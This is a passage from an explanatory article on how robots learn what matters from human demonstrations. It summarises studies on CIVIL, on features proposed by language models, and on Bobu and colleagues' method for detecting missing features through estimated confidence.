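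Ten people then taught a real arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about 9 with markers and speech. With seven minutes of data, policies trained with CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests, and those trained with plain cloning in about 40%. Marking therefore more than made up for having fewer demonstrations, but perhaps not only by identifying the right object. The plain policy failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests even though the cup always started in the same place, so CIVIL may also have learned the movement more reliably.

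### Features missing from the robot's list

All these methods need a way to represent the feature that matters. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying and the preference questions choose from a fixed list of features. Suppose a demonstrator steers round a houseplant, and the list contains the laptop but not the plant. Avoiding the plant may vary the distance from the laptop, so the robot would ask about the laptop. CIVIL is more flexible because people can put a marker on any object, but a marker provides only a position, not a weight or a temperature. In the user study, the software also matched people's words to a prepared list of object descriptions.

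A language model can extend the list of features. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses one to propose features that could explain the demonstrations, then weights them with inverse reinforcement learning. The proposals reflect what people usually care about, which helps with common concerns such as laptops but less with one household's habits. The two studies by Merker and colleagues also use language models, to filter features by judging what a typical person would consider necessary. If a guest has a severe apple allergy, the distance from the apple may matter a great deal, but the first method would drop it without asking. With the informed prior, the robot could still correct the mistake, because the prior only pulls the apple's weight towards zero.

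A robot may at least be able to detect that it is missing a relevant feature. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) infer $\beta$ together with the feature weights instead of fixing it in advance. If some combination of known features explains what the person did, a high $\beta$ fits best. If none does, the behaviour looks random and a low $\beta$ fits best whatever the weights. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input.

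Bobu and colleagues collected demonstrations from 12 people using a robot arm whose model had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot's confidence in the right feature was high for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their bodies, which the model had no feature for, confidence was low for every combination of feature weights.

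The same idea reduces errors when people correct a robot by pushing it. Someone who straightens a tilted cup may also lower the arm slightly, and a robot whose only feature is height would infer that the person wants the arm lower. In a study with 12 other people, a robot that took its confidence into account made significantly smaller errors after such corrections than one that did not, though it still did not learn to keep the cup upright. The two did equally well when they had the relevant feature.

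Low confidence does not reveal every missing feature. Bobu and colleagues changed the starting position so that some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. It had no feature for distance from the body, but protecting the laptop explained the path well, so it had no reason to ask. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because some people had taken paths that ignored the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common as robots consider more possible goals, because a wrong explanation is then more likely to fit. They see no way to expose these mistakes without much more human input.
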